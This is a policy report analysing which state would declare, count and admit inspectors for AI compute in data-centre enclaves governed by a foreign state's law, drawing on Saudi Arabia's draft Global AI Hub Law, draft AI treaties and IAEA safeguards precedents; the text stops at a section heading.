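# Attributing AI Compute in Foreign-Jurisdiction Data Centres to States under International Agreements

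## Data centres on one state's soil under another state's law

AI compute is the computing capacity that companies and governments use to train and run AI models. For the most advanced models it consists of specialised chips, often tens of thousands of them in one data centre. The state where a data centre stands can normally license, tax and search it, or cut off its power, as it can with any other building. Proposals for international agreements on AI rely on this, because chips in a very large building are easier to find and count than software. An agreement could set a compute cap, which limits either how much AI computing capacity a state may have or how much computation one training run may use. It could also require declarations, in which each state formally reports to a treaty body the sites, chips or training runs it answers for, and let inspectors check them.

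Some governments now offer, or plan to offer, data centres that stand on one state's territory but are governed wholly or partly by another state's law. This report calls such a site an enclave, whether it is a whole data centre or a marked-off part of one. The host state is the state where the enclave stands, and the guest state is the state whose law applies inside it under an agreement with the host. An agreement on compute would need a rule of attribution that assigns the compute in enclaves to a state for declaring, counting or accountability.

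Suppose a company headquartered in state O runs an enclave on the soil of a host state, H, under the law of a guest state, G. The enclave holds 100,000 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Nvidia rates the chip at up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them would draw up to 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. California's 2025 law on frontier AI starts to apply at that size.

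Suppose that H, G and O all join an agreement that caps each state's computing capacity. One of them has to count the data centre's 100,000 H100-equivalents toward its cap. H can argue that it promised not to enter the building, G that it owns none of the chips, and O that it is not responsible for a private firm operating abroad under another state's law. All three arguments are reasonable, and a tight cap gives each government a motive to make its own. The three could also dispute which of them must admit inspectors, and which is responsible if the company hides a forbidden training run there. The same state need not be the answer to all three questions.

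### Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law

On 14 April 2025 Saudi Arabia's telecommunications regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), opened a month of public comment on a draft Global AI Hub Law. *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025), a client note from the international law firm CMS, says that enactment would make the kingdom the first G20 country with a comprehensive legal framework for sovereign data centres. In its announcement, CST (2025) described a "private" model for foreign states that want to host their own data and services, and "extended" and "virtual" models for major AI and cloud companies that want to serve customers worldwide from Saudi soil. As CMS points out, the term "AI" occurs only in the draft's title. The body refers to "advanced technologies".

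*Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (Clyde & Co, 2025) quotes a definition under which a hub is either a standalone data centre or a physically isolated and clearly demarcated section of one. A hub can therefore be a single hall in a larger building whose other halls remain under ordinary Saudi law.

| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
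| Who operates it | The guest state | A company with Saudi approval | A service provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia, with Saudi approval |
| Whose law governs | The guest state's | The guest state's, at least for data and services | For customers' content, the law of the state where the customer has its domicile or incorporation |
| Bilateral agreement between states | Required | Required, plus an agreement with the operator | Not necessarily |
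| Immunities | Similar to diplomatic ones, on terms set in the agreement | Unclear; probably weaker | None specified |
| What Saudi Arabia keeps | Emergency entry; termination | As for private hubs unless the parties agree otherwise; Saudi law over the operator outside the hub | Approval of providers and foreign states; power to act against harmful hosting; termination |

The private hub is the closest to an embassy. Under the draft law, the guest state would have immunities for its "staff, premises, communications, data and technology stack", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law*. The bilateral agreement would set the extent of those immunities. Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025), an article-by-article summary, explains that the guest state would manage the site and Saudi Arabia would supply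 protection and resources.

The exception is emergencies, when Saudi officials could enter. O'Connell (2025), in *KSA*, a client note from the law firm Bird & Bird, gives fire and national emergency as grounds for entry, and Singh (2025), in *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law*, adds floods and cybersecurity threats. Cybersecurity would be the most useful ground for a host state that wanted access, because officials can suspect a threat at almost any time and may need to inspect the machines to rule it out. A fire, by contrast, is visible from outside and ends once it is put out.

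The extended hub, which puts a company between the two states, is the model that fits H's enclave. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* describes two agreements behind each such hub, one between the operator and the Saudi authority and one between the guest state and that authority. Pinsent Masons reports that the guest state would also have to guarantee that the operator obeys the relevant laws and follows international best practice on data protection and cybersecurity. That guarantee is an early form of state responsibility for what a private company does in an enclave, although it concerns data protection, not the size of a training run.

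Lawyers and reporters who read the draft disagree about two features of the extended hub that bear on attribution. The first is whom it serves. O'Connell describes a site that hosts data for the guest country, with a company as manager. Clyde & Co describes a company that hosts for itself or its own subscribers, which better fits the regulator's pitch to AI and cloud firms. If Clyde & Co is right, the guest state may never use the machines that run under its law. The second is which law binds the operator. Most summaries give the guest state's law, but according to EnterpriseAM's *Sovereign AI data centers to land in the Kingdom*, the operator manages the hub in compliance with Saudi law while guest-country law covers the data. A provision in Al Tamimi & Company's summary, which keeps operators subject to Saudi law outside the hub unless the kingdom exempts them, may explain the difference.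 On that reading, the company in the example would be subject to G's law for what its chips do and to H's law for its payroll and delivery trucks.

Under the virtual model, foreign law applies to content. The draft would give the courts and authorities of a "designated foreign state" exclusive jurisdiction over the software, applications, data, text, audio, video and images that customers store, transmit or process through the hub. O'Connell explains that those courts could order a provider to produce, disclose or preserve content, and that Saudi authorities would help enforce their final orders. The chips and the building are not content, so Singh describes virtual hubs as sites that Saudi Arabia itself regulates. A customer's trained model would seem to count as content, since it is software and data, so a foreign state's law could govern the model while Saudi law governs the processors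 that produced it. A provider with customers in several countries could run work under several legal systems on the same rack.

Saudi Arabia would keep significant powers in every case. The Council of Ministers or its delegate could end any agreement or approval to protect the kingdom's safety, national security and sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations with the foreign state lapsed. Saudi authorities could also act against a virtual hub when they reasonably consider that the hosting could be a harmful act against the kingdom "or any other state", in the wording that Pinsent Masons quotes. A government could try to apply that wording to a dangerous training run, though nobody drafted it for that purpose. The Saudi authority would also maintain a register of all hubs with the corresponding foreign states and agreements, according to O'Connell. A host with such a register has the information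 any declaration must start with, namely which enclaves exist and which state each is associated with, but it would not know from the register how many chips each enclave contains.

The legal protections continue after the arrangement is terminated so that customers can move their data elsewhere. Pinsent Masons gives a general period of 120 days, or longer if the termination notice allows it. Al Tamimi & Company applies the 120 days to virtual hubs and says the bilateral agreement sets the period for private and extended hubs. If H and G had agreed on 120 days, the company could finish four training runs of 10²⁶ operations between the notice and the end of its privileges. Termination would therefore let H remove an enclave, but it would be a poor way to stop activity already under way inside one.

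According to Al Tamimi & Company's summary, the draft also requires private hubs to operate in line with international law. By default, the same provision would apply to extended hubs. If H and G had both joined an agreement on compute, H could argue that a breach of that agreement also breached the hub's terms. G might not accept H as the judge of that.

It is not clear whether Saudi Arabia's Global AI Hub Law is in force. CMS's country guide *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, online in May 2026, said the kingdom had not enacted the draft. The table of recent Saudi AI and data instruments in DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (July 2026) omits the law, but this is weak evidence because the table mostly covers the work of other regulators. In August, an investor brochure from the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT), *KSA's National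 Service Catalogue for AI Data Centers* (2026), referred to the "new Global AI Hub Law" and offered all three kinds of hub under it. The brochure cites no royal decree and gives no date of entry into force, and no public notice of enactment had come to light by early December 2026. The most likely explanation is that the ministry is marketing the law before its formal adoption. A final text may exist or be close, and it may differ from the April 2025 draft.

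The brochure suggests one such difference. In it, MCIT promises "full sovereignty and diplomatic immunity" for both extended and private hubs, with law-enforcement jurisdiction following the guest country. In 2025 CMS found the draft unclear on privileges for extended hubs, and Singh called those privileges limited. If the final law matches the brochure, a company's AI data centre could have protection that the draft spelled out only for a foreign government's own site.

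### Government records and AI training

The idea predates the Saudi draft and began on a much smaller scale than AI. In 2017 Estonia agreed with Luxembourg to keep copies of its essential state databases in a data centre there, so that the Estonian government could keep working if an attack or a disaster destroyed its servers at home. Luxembourg undertook to treat the premises as inviolable, so its officials may not enter or search them without Estonia's consent. Monaco later made a similar arrangement with Luxembourg. Luxembourg calls these sites e-embassies, but the more common names are "data embassy" and "digital embassy". Both mean an enclave that holds a foreign government's data and systems under diplomatic-style protections.

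Interest has widened since. In May 2026 the World Economic Forum published a framework for digital embassies, and the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, published a paper on the subject. Companies in the Gulf now offer "digital embassies" commercially. The term covers facilities of very different scale, and that difference is decisive for arms control. A backup of a land register needs disks, a secure room and hardly any AI chips, so it would fall far below any threshold that negotiators would be likely to set in a compute cap. The enclave in H is on a different scale, even if H and G copied the Luxembourg agreement word for word.

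So far, the evidence that anyone is building enclaves of that second sort consists of offers and intentions. CST aimed two of its three models at AI and cloud companies from the start. Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that political analysts and industry insiders expected the hub law to help Saudi Arabia obtain restricted AI chips, which both the kingdom and foreign firms would need to build AI systems there. The same report said Nvidia had just agreed to ship 18,000 advanced chips to the kingdom's state-owned Public Investment Fund, as the first stage of a plan for several hundred thousand chips and 500 megawatts over five years. The hub law was still a draft at the time, so the deal shows that large-scale AI hardware is heading for Saudi Arabia, but does not show that the hardware needs an enclave or will be placed in one.

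The ministry's catalogue goes further than anything in 2025. It describes private hubs as AI data centres that foreign governments establish, and extended hubs as places where governments and private operators run AI workloads. The ministry offers to waive customs duty on graphics processors, the usual AI chips, for qualifying investors. By its figures, the kingdom's data-centre capacity has grown from about 70 megawatts in 2021 to about 470 in 2026, with 3 gigawatts for AI planned by 2030. The 100,000 chips in the example would alone take 70 megawatts, around a seventh of today's total. An enclave of that size would be large for the kingdom now but ordinary by 2030 if the plan holds.

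Much of the ministry's pitch concerns inference, which means running models that have already been trained. MCIT advertises delays of about 30 milliseconds to more than three billion people. Delays that short help someone waiting for a chatbot's reply but matter very little to a training run that lasts a month. But the ministry defines AI data centres as facilities that both train and run models, and many of the same chips can do either job. A cap on total capacity would cover both uses, while a cap on the size of training runs would require someone to find out what the chips were doing, which is hard in an enclave.

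The MCIT catalogue lists no guest state, signed bilateral agreement or operating hub. So far, one government is advertising enclaves with serious training capacity, and there is no public evidence that a customer has bought one.

### Five ways to connect a site to a state

A company builds an ordinary data centre in its own country, under that country's law, with chips it owns and staff it employs. Every test of whose compute it is gives the same result, so a treaty can refer to "a state's compute" without needing to define the phrase. In an enclave, where a data centre sits on one state's soil under another state's law, at least five connections that usually tie a data centre to a single state are split between states.

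Territory is the simplest basis for attribution. The enclave stands in H, and no agreement with G changes that. Inviolability restricts what H's officials may do there, but the land remains H's, just as a foreign embassy in Paris is still in France. The promise of "full sovereignty" in the Saudi brochure is loose, because the Saudi government keeps its sovereignty if its own ministers can decide to end the arrangement.

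Jurisdiction means a state's legal authority to make and enforce rules for a place, person or company. G has most of the jurisdiction inside the enclave because H has agreed to that. H keeps emergency powers, the right to terminate, and ordinary legal authority outside the enclave. O also has some jurisdiction, since states commonly regulate their own companies abroad, for instance by forbidding them to supply certain customers. If an attribution rule assigned compute to "the state with jurisdiction", the three states could therefore dispute which of them that was.

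Control is the practical power to decide what happens, whatever the law provides. The company's engineers hold the passwords and choose which jobs run. H has a crude but quick form of control, because it can stop everything by cutting the power. G may have less control than either. Unless it has stationed its own officials at the site, it may have little beyond its laws and the ability to phone the site. The state with the strongest legal claim over the enclave could easily be the one least able to say what is running there.

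Ownership means title to the chips. In the example, the company owns them, which supports attribution to O, but a state fund in H could own them instead. The first Nvidia shipment to Saudi Arabia was for a state fund. If such a fund leased its chips to the operator, the hardware would belong to H but operate under G's law.

Operation, meaning the daily running of the site, is attributed here to the company and through it to O, its home state, where it is headquartered or incorporated. The home state can be hard to identify when the operator is a subsidiary. The provider of a virtual hub must be a Saudi company, but nothing in the summaries of the draft rules out a Saudi subsidiary of an American or Chinese company.

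A hub's connections to each state depend on the kind of hub. If G had built a private hub and run it with its own staff and chips, everything except territory and a few reserved powers would link the hub to G. In a virtual hub, territory and the operator's incorporation link the hub to H, while legal authority over the content is divided among the customers' home states. A rule that works well for one kind of hub can therefore give an odd result for another, and an operator with a choice of hubs could pick the one whose compute would be attributed to the most convenient state.

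### Where AI agreements stand

No international agreement in force caps AI compute or provides for anyone to verify how much of it a state has. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web, and neither the United States nor China signed. On 23 November, Al Jazeera reported, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, and said it should have independent oversight. Such a framework would eventually have to settle what the overseers may count and where, which the Paris Call does not address.

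Negotiators who took up this question would have four options. They could assign an enclave's compute to the host state, which has the land and the power supply, to the guest state, whose law applies inside, or to the operator's home state, which has authority over the company that runs the machines. They could also divide the duties so that, for example, the guest state declares the chips, the host state admits the inspectors, and the operator's home state is responsible for the company's conduct.

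No published draft agreement appears to deal directly with enclaves, so none of the four has an official text or established defenders. The versions examined here are reconstructed from draft AI treaties on other matters, existing international law, and practice under arms-control agreements that covered one state's weapons or facilities on another's soil.

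## What draft AI agreements say about whose compute is declared

Arms control agreements have capped stocks, limited activities and required declarations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites several examples as precedents for its draft AI agreement. START I, a 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, capped each side's stock of deployed nuclear warheads at 6,000 and required each side to declare the locations of its strategic weapons to the other. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited an activity by banning underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. An enclave can cause serious problems for one of these kinds of rule and very few for another, because they depend on attribution in different ways.

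A cap on a state's stock of chips needs the strictest attribution rule, because every chip has to count toward exactly one state's total. If H and G both had to count the enclave's 100,000 H100-equivalents, one of them would lose room under its cap for no reason. If neither did, that compute would fall under no cap. Governments would also need the rule before they settled the numbers, since none could sensibly accept a cap without knowing which chips it covered.

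A limit on training runs depends less on assigning compute to a single state, because H, G and O can all forbid the same run without harm, provided at least one of them has the means to stop it. Such a limit is weaker against a company that splits a run between sites. If the limit were 10²⁴ operations, the company could do 6 × 10²³ in the enclave and as many again in a data centre in O. A state that checked only its own territory would find a legal run, so someone has to add the two halves together to detect the breach.

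Under a duty to declare sites, failing to declare a site is a more serious problem than declaring it twice. A treaty body that received two declarations of the same enclave could match them by address and chip serial number. If it received none, the other declarations would not reveal the omission. A declaration is also of little use until someone lets inspectors in to check it.

The most complete published drafts limit training runs and require declarations, but they do not cap any state's stock of AI chips. The dispute over whose cap the enclave's chips count toward would therefore arise only if negotiators added such caps. Scher and colleagues come closest with a clause that would let the agreement's governing council limit the total number of AI chips made each year, but would not divide that total among states.

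### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until it can be done safely. MIRI's draft has two versions, their paper and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The website version would create an International Superintelligence Agency with its own inspectors and an executive council of 15 states. In the paper, the council at first consists of only the United States and China, and a technical body coordinates the parties' own monitoring.

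Both versions ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The example enclave could complete a run a hundred times that size in a month, so it would pass the limit in about seven hours. Both versions also regulate any "covered chip cluster", a group of connected or co-located chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity. The enclave has over 6,000 times that capacity, so the draft clearly covers it. The draft is much less clear about which state has to act, because the wording that assigns duties to states changes from article to article. That wording is almost identical in the two versions.

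| Duty | Wording that identifies the state | State in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent work toward superintelligence (Article I) | "within their borders and jurisdictions" | H and G; arguably O |
| Forbid or report large training runs (Article IV) | "any entity within its jurisdiction" | G and O; H if jurisdiction follows territory |
| Keep chip clusters in declared facilities (Article V) | "within their jurisdiction" | G or H |
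| File a register of clusters (Article V) | "their" clusters | Unclear |
| Admit a challenge inspection (Article X) | "the nation in which the site is present" | H |
| Remove clusters before withdrawing (Article XV) | "its territory" | H |

Article I is fairly easy to apply. The enclave is within H's borders and G's jurisdiction, so both must prevent forbidden work there. This overlap is an advantage for a general ban. A lawyer could argue that "borders and jurisdictions" covers only places that are within both a state's borders and its jurisdiction, but that reading would defeat the purpose of a treaty meant to stop superintelligence anywhere.

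Article IV applies to the company more than to the building. Each party must stop any "entity within its jurisdiction" from exceeding the limit, and must report runs above 10²² operations before they begin. O can hardly deny that a company incorporated under its law is within its jurisdiction, and G's law governs what the company does in the enclave. This wording also helps with the split run, because O has authority over the company at both sites. The report must include the training code and an estimate of the operations, and inspectors must have supervised access to the data, all of which H would struggle to provide.

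The two versions differ on what happens after the report. Under the version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the company could start if the agency had not replied within 30 days, although the agency could extend that period. A correct filing from G might then be enough, even if nobody had visited the enclave. In the paper, American and Chinese inspectors must be physically present at the facility and approve the run in writing. The company could not train without them, so it and G would want to let the inspectors in.

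Article V would require each party to file a register of its clusters within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. G could require all this from the operator under its own law, but H would know only the address and perhaps what had passed through customs. If H tried to solve this by ending the enclave and bringing the site back under its own law, a 120-day wind-down, such as the general period in the Saudi draft, would take all the time allowed for the first register.

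A smaller complication is that co-located chips can form a single cluster. One of the drafters' examples is three eight-chip servers in the same building. G's enclave could be a single hall, as the Saudi draft allows. If it held 12 H100s and the hall next door, under H's law, held another 12, the building would contain a covered cluster of 24, but each state could count fewer than 16 in its own hall. Nobody would overlook a cluster at the scale of the example enclave, but H and G would still have to agree on who listed which racks.

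### Declaring under one article, opening under another

Neither version defines "jurisdiction". H would argue that it means legal authority, so G should declare the enclave. H could point out that the drafters used "territory" in Articles X and XV and "borders" in Article I, so they presumably meant something different by "jurisdiction" in Article V. G would answer that the drafters used the terms loosely. G could cite an appendix on finding chips, where Scher and colleagues expect each country to locate all the clusters "within its borders", which would make H responsible for declaring the enclave.

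G's reading is probably closer to what the drafters had in mind. Under the notes on Article V from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, large data centres would stay in private hands, overseen by the agency and "the domestic government". Domestic authorities would find chips by ordering owners to report them, studying sales records, interviewing technicians and sending in the police. This describes a single government with full powers over everything on its soil, but in the enclave those powers are divided. G can order the operator to report, while H can question the local builders and controls the police. However, the text supports H's reading better, and a government that wanted to avoid declaring could rely on either argument without obvious bad faith. The enclave could therefore be missing from both governments' registers, even if each government considers its own complete.

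Article X is clearer because it depends on location. Once the council has approved a challenge inspection, H must grant access within 24 hours. If G is the state that declares under Article V, G would be responsible for the contents of the register and H for access to the data centre. H would also have promised G that the premises were inviolable, so it might need G's consent to meet the deadline. Article X does not oblige G to consent. Article V might also bind G, because it requires "Parties" to provide timely access to relevant facilities, but it sets no deadline and does not name a state.

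Two other details of Article X assume that the state with the territory is also the state with something to hide. First, inspectors need the approval of "the Party being inspected", which could mean H, whose territory they enter, or G, whose law and perhaps secrets they encounter. The treaty body is expected to keep lists of approved inspectors, but this would prevent a dispute at the time of inspection only if both states had already approved the same people. Second, the draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one party's territory, unless the council changes the number. A host with ten guests, each with one enclave, would therefore face at most two inspections a year per enclave on average, even if none were used on its own data centres. Because the limit applies to the whole territory, hosting more enclaves would reduce the number of inspections available for each.

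MIRI's draft agreement models its challenge inspection on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Scher and colleagues quote the relevant passage. The Convention allows inspection in a state's territory or "any other place under the jurisdiction or control" of that state, which could cover G as well as H. Article X of the draft omits this wording, though nothing in the commentary suggests that Scher and colleagues rejected it. They seem to have written for sites where it would make no difference.

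Two provisions in the draft could limit the damage. Under Article VII, parties accept continuous on-site verification at declared clusters. If the treaty body cannot get enough assurance about how the chips are being used, the machines must be switched off and kept off under supervision. If H and G blocked each other over access to a declared enclave, the data centre would therefore sit idle by default, giving both governments and the company a strong reason to settle. H could enforce the shutdown by cutting the power. But this protection applies only if somebody has declared the enclave.

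Article XI covers disputes, including those about ambiguous situations. A party that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself, after which the complainant can go to the executive council. A state that suspected the enclave could save time by complaining to H and G at the same time, because asking them in turn could take ten days. The council decides by majority in the website version but acts only by consensus in the paper. Under the paper's rule, if G or O were the United States or China, that state could block a ruling on its own enclave, and the challenge inspection too.

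Only Article VIII deals with activity spread over several states. It bars parties from assisting banned AI research in any way, including by hosting it or providing chips. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one jurisdiction that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. Each state would be responsible for stopping its own part. In the enclave case, H would be in breach if it knowingly hosted banned research, whatever G's law allowed. This approach suits prohibitions, which can bind every state at once, but it would not settle which of the three states had to file the register.

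### Clauses on states outside the agreement

Under Article I of MIRI's draft, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Article VI supports this with trade controls that set a presumption of approval for AI chip sales within or between parties, and a presumption of denial for sales to non-party states or to "entities outside a Party State".

These clauses give uneven results for enclaves. Suppose H and O are parties and G is not. If the company buys the chips, it can describe the purchase as a sale within the group of parties, since the building is in H and the company is from O. If G's government buys the same chips for the same hall, as it might for a private hub, it is a non-party buyer and would probably be refused. If instead G is a party and H is not, the enclave is under a party's law but outside every party's territory. The outcome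 then depends on whether "outside" refers to the company or to the place where the chips end up.

Scher and colleagues note that their trade controls would still let non-parties rent chips remotely in a party's data centres, where the treaty's monitoring would apply, though parties could also ban such rentals. A non-party government might therefore find it easier to rent from an ordinary data centre in H than to have an enclave there. The treaty would encourage, but not oblige, parties to help find dangerous AI work in non-party states. As a last resort, Article XII would permit any party to sabotage or attack AI facilities used in a serious breach, whether or not the state concerned had joined.

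Withdrawal requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must move all covered clusters out of its territory and into approved control, or make them permanently inoperable. If G withdrew, this requirement would not cover its enclave, which is on H's territory. If H withdrew, it would have to dismantle a data centre governed by the law of G, which would still be a party in good standing. In their notes on this article, Scher and colleagues mention the option of moving key AI infrastructure to third countries, which could seize or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. This is the closest they come to designing an enclave, and it would work only if the host kept the power to enter, which guest states normally ask hosts to give up.

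Membership is a practical question for the Gulf. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies how an agreement with a training limit like MIRI's should end. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, and that some states with less but still significant AI capability may not. Saudi Arabia is not among the assumed signatories. If it did not sign, an American company's hub there would be in a non-signatory state, though the company would come from a signatory.

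Both versions call their text illustrative, so it would be unfair to treat any of this as a drafting failure. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version says it was not written by policymakers or people well versed in international law. Both versions describe their numbers as guesses and leave many details to annexes that are not fully written. They also point out that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left the specifics of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. An annex could define "jurisdiction" in a paragraph. For the harder case of an enclave, Scher and colleagues have a possible model in Taiwan, which is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts nuclear inspections through a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. H, G and the treaty body could sign something similar. The definition would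 be easy to write once governments had agreed on its content, but MIRI's text provides no default if they do not agree.

### An earlier treaty draft

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a shorter text. It caps the computation used to develop an AI system, again at 10²⁴ operations, and does not restrict how many chips a state may have.

Its reporting clause has no territorial or legal qualifier. Each party undertakes to report "the amount and locations of large concentrations of advanced hardware" to the relevant international authorities. Read literally, this would oblige H, G, O and every other party to report the enclave if they knew of it. A more natural reading limits the duty to each state's own hardware, which again raises the question of what "own" means. The draft also does not define a large concentration, although 100,000 H100-equivalents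 would surely be one.

Other clauses do specify a connection, but it varies. Parties would negotiate a protocol for independent evaluators to investigate "within their borders", which for the enclave means H. They would also regulate developers who act under their "jurisdiction", which could mean G or O. As in MIRI's draft, territory determines which state admits investigators, and legal jurisdiction determines which state controls the company. Here, though, the access clause is only a promise to negotiate, so the parties could address enclaves in those negotiations, before anyone relied on the wording. If they did not, any dispute under Miotti's text would be left to negotiation or other peaceful means, with no council to decide it.

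### What verification studies assume about states

Researchers have also studied how inspectors could verify compliance with an AI agreement, and negotiators would probably build on this work. Most of it concerns what the chips are doing, and much less of it addresses which government should declare them.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a hypothetical bilateral agreement under which the United States and China check each other's compliance. Each state would both report its chips and admit the foreign inspectors who would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras. One technical alternative is a chip whose location can be verified by how quickly it responds to servers around the world. For the enclave, this would establish that the chips were in H, which is not in dispute, but not whose law applied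 or who had to declare them. Scher and Thiergart also observe that monitoring is easier when compute is concentrated, because fewer governments have to take part. But enclaves can concentrate the chips in one country and still increase the number of governments whose cooperation inspectors need.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, uses a similar pair of roles. A "Prover" state tries to show that it is complying and a "Verifier" state examines the evidence. Under some agreements each state does both. The report distinguishes cooperative methods, which need the Prover's active participation, from unilateral ones such as satellite imagery. For an enclave, the Prover would have to be two governments acting together, or one that could commit the other. Satellite imagery would help to find a data centre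 in H but would not show whether G's law applies inside it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to addressing the problem. Its Prover can be a government that constrains private companies "within its territory", which is the same assumption. But it places the duty to declare on the organisations that own or use large amounts of compute, and has them declare ownership and use separately. This is a good start for the enclave. The company would report that it owned the chips, any large customer would report what it ran on them, and nobody would have to settle what "jurisdiction" means to get these facts. If the treaty bound only states, one of them would still have to be responsible for making the company report and for any false statement it made.

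Baker and colleagues also list wider challenges for verification, including how to bring in every state that hosts large-scale compute, since a host could misuse the chips or rent them to a party. Another is how to tell whether a cloud provider or its customer is to blame for a breach, and whether a government was behind it. They suggest using reporting duties as evidence. A cloud provider or host government should normally notice a violation on its compute or territory before an international inspector does, so its failure to report one may indicate complicity. That inference is reasonable for an ordinary data centre but much weaker for H, which may have noticed nothing because it had promised G not to look.

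## The case for the host state: IAEA safeguards on foreign-operated facilities

The simplest way to fix these drafts would be to require H to declare every AI chip in its territory, regardless of who owns the chips or which law applies at the site. Buildings do not move, and almost every site on land lies in the territory of exactly one state. If each party had to declare everything within its borders, H would have to include the enclave in its register, and neither H nor G could leave it out by disputing the meaning of "jurisdiction".

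A territorial rule is also hard to game, because a sale alone does not change which state the chips count toward. If chips counted toward their owner's state instead, the company could sell all 100,000 to a fund in another country on 31 December and lease them back the same day. O's total would fall by 100,000 H100-equivalents although no machine had moved or stopped.

H also has practical powers that neither G nor O can replace. The local grid supplies the electricity, H's customs officers can open incoming crates of chips, and H's consulates issue the visas that inspectors need even when G has invited them into the hall. Every attribution rule therefore needs H's cooperation, which is a good reason to place the duty on H from the start.

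Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that the comparison with nuclear energy is appealing because frontier AI depends on huge, visible and expensive infrastructure. The comparison is especially useful here because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, has long dealt with plants that one state's companies build, own or fuel in another state.

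### What a state declares under IAEA safeguards

Safeguards are the accounts, inspections, seals and cameras the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. The five states it recognises as nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) accept only the safeguards they volunteer for.

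The template for the compulsory agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153. According to a later IAEA paper, it moved safeguards from arrangements for single facilities to one agreement for a state's whole fuel cycle. Under its opening paragraph, the state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful activities "within its territory, under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere".

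The word "or" extends this formula beyond territory. In the enclave, it would apply to H through territory and G through jurisdiction, and it might apply to O through control if O's government directed the company. An AI agreement that borrowed the wording would leave no gap, but it would not choose the host over the other states, so supporters of a host rule need more than the formula to make their case.

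Under the rules on transfers in paragraph 91, when nuclear material moves between countries, the exporter is responsible for it until the recipient takes over, which must happen no later than the material's arrival at its destination. The two states agree on the exact point, and the exporter tells the agency in advance. Exactly one of the two states is responsible at any time. A state does not become responsible merely because a shipment crosses its territory or travels under its flag, so even under these rules territory matters only once the material has arrived.

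Notice is compulsory for transfers above one "effective kilogram", a unit that weights uranium by its enrichment. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the weight in kilograms is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so a tonne of reactor fuel at 4 per cent comes to 1.6 effective kilograms. The H100-equivalent could serve the same purpose for chips, since it measures a shipment by its computing power. The exporter normally gives notice at least two weeks before packing, so that inspectors can measure and seal the material. The importer also gives notice, so that inspectors can check the material when it is unpacked.

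For the enclave, O would announce a shipment of 100,000 H100s and H would take responsibility on arrival. Inspectors could record the serial numbers as workers unpacked the chips, before they moved them into the hall. G might object that it was the recipient, because the chips were going to a site under its law. The IAEA template does not define "recipient State", presumably because its drafters saw no need to distinguish the state that receives a shipment from the state where it ends up. Negotiators of an AI agreement would have to define it.

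After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear sites. The IAEA responded with a second template, its *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997). A state that accepts an additional protocol must declare certain nuclear research "carried out anywhere" if it funds, specifically authorises or controls the research, or if someone does the research on its behalf. A government that pays for such research in a foreign laboratory therefore has to declare it.

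The state where the laboratory is located may have weaker obligations. If it neither funds nor controls sensitive research within its borders, such as work on uranium enrichment, it need only make "every reasonable effort" to inform the agency. A state that cannot give inspectors access to a research site it has declared must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means. This allowance makes sense for a government that funds research in another country, where it cannot admit inspectors itself.

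These weaker duties apply to research that involves no nuclear material. INFCIRC/153 does not excuse a host from its duties over nuclear material because inspecting it would be awkward. An AI agreement on the same pattern would require H to declare every chip in the enclave, while G or O would declare any training run it had commissioned there. H would have only a weak duty to report the run. The nuclear texts therefore give more support for attributing hardware to the host than for attributing the hardware's use to it.

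The additional protocol also gives the agency a way to detect missing declarations. Exporting states report sales of listed nuclear equipment every quarter, including where the buyer intends to use it, and the importing state must confirm the details within 60 days if the agency asks. A similar rule for chips could reveal an enclave that neither H nor G had declared, because the supplier's government would have reported where the chips were going.

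### Akkuyu, Bushehr and Urenco

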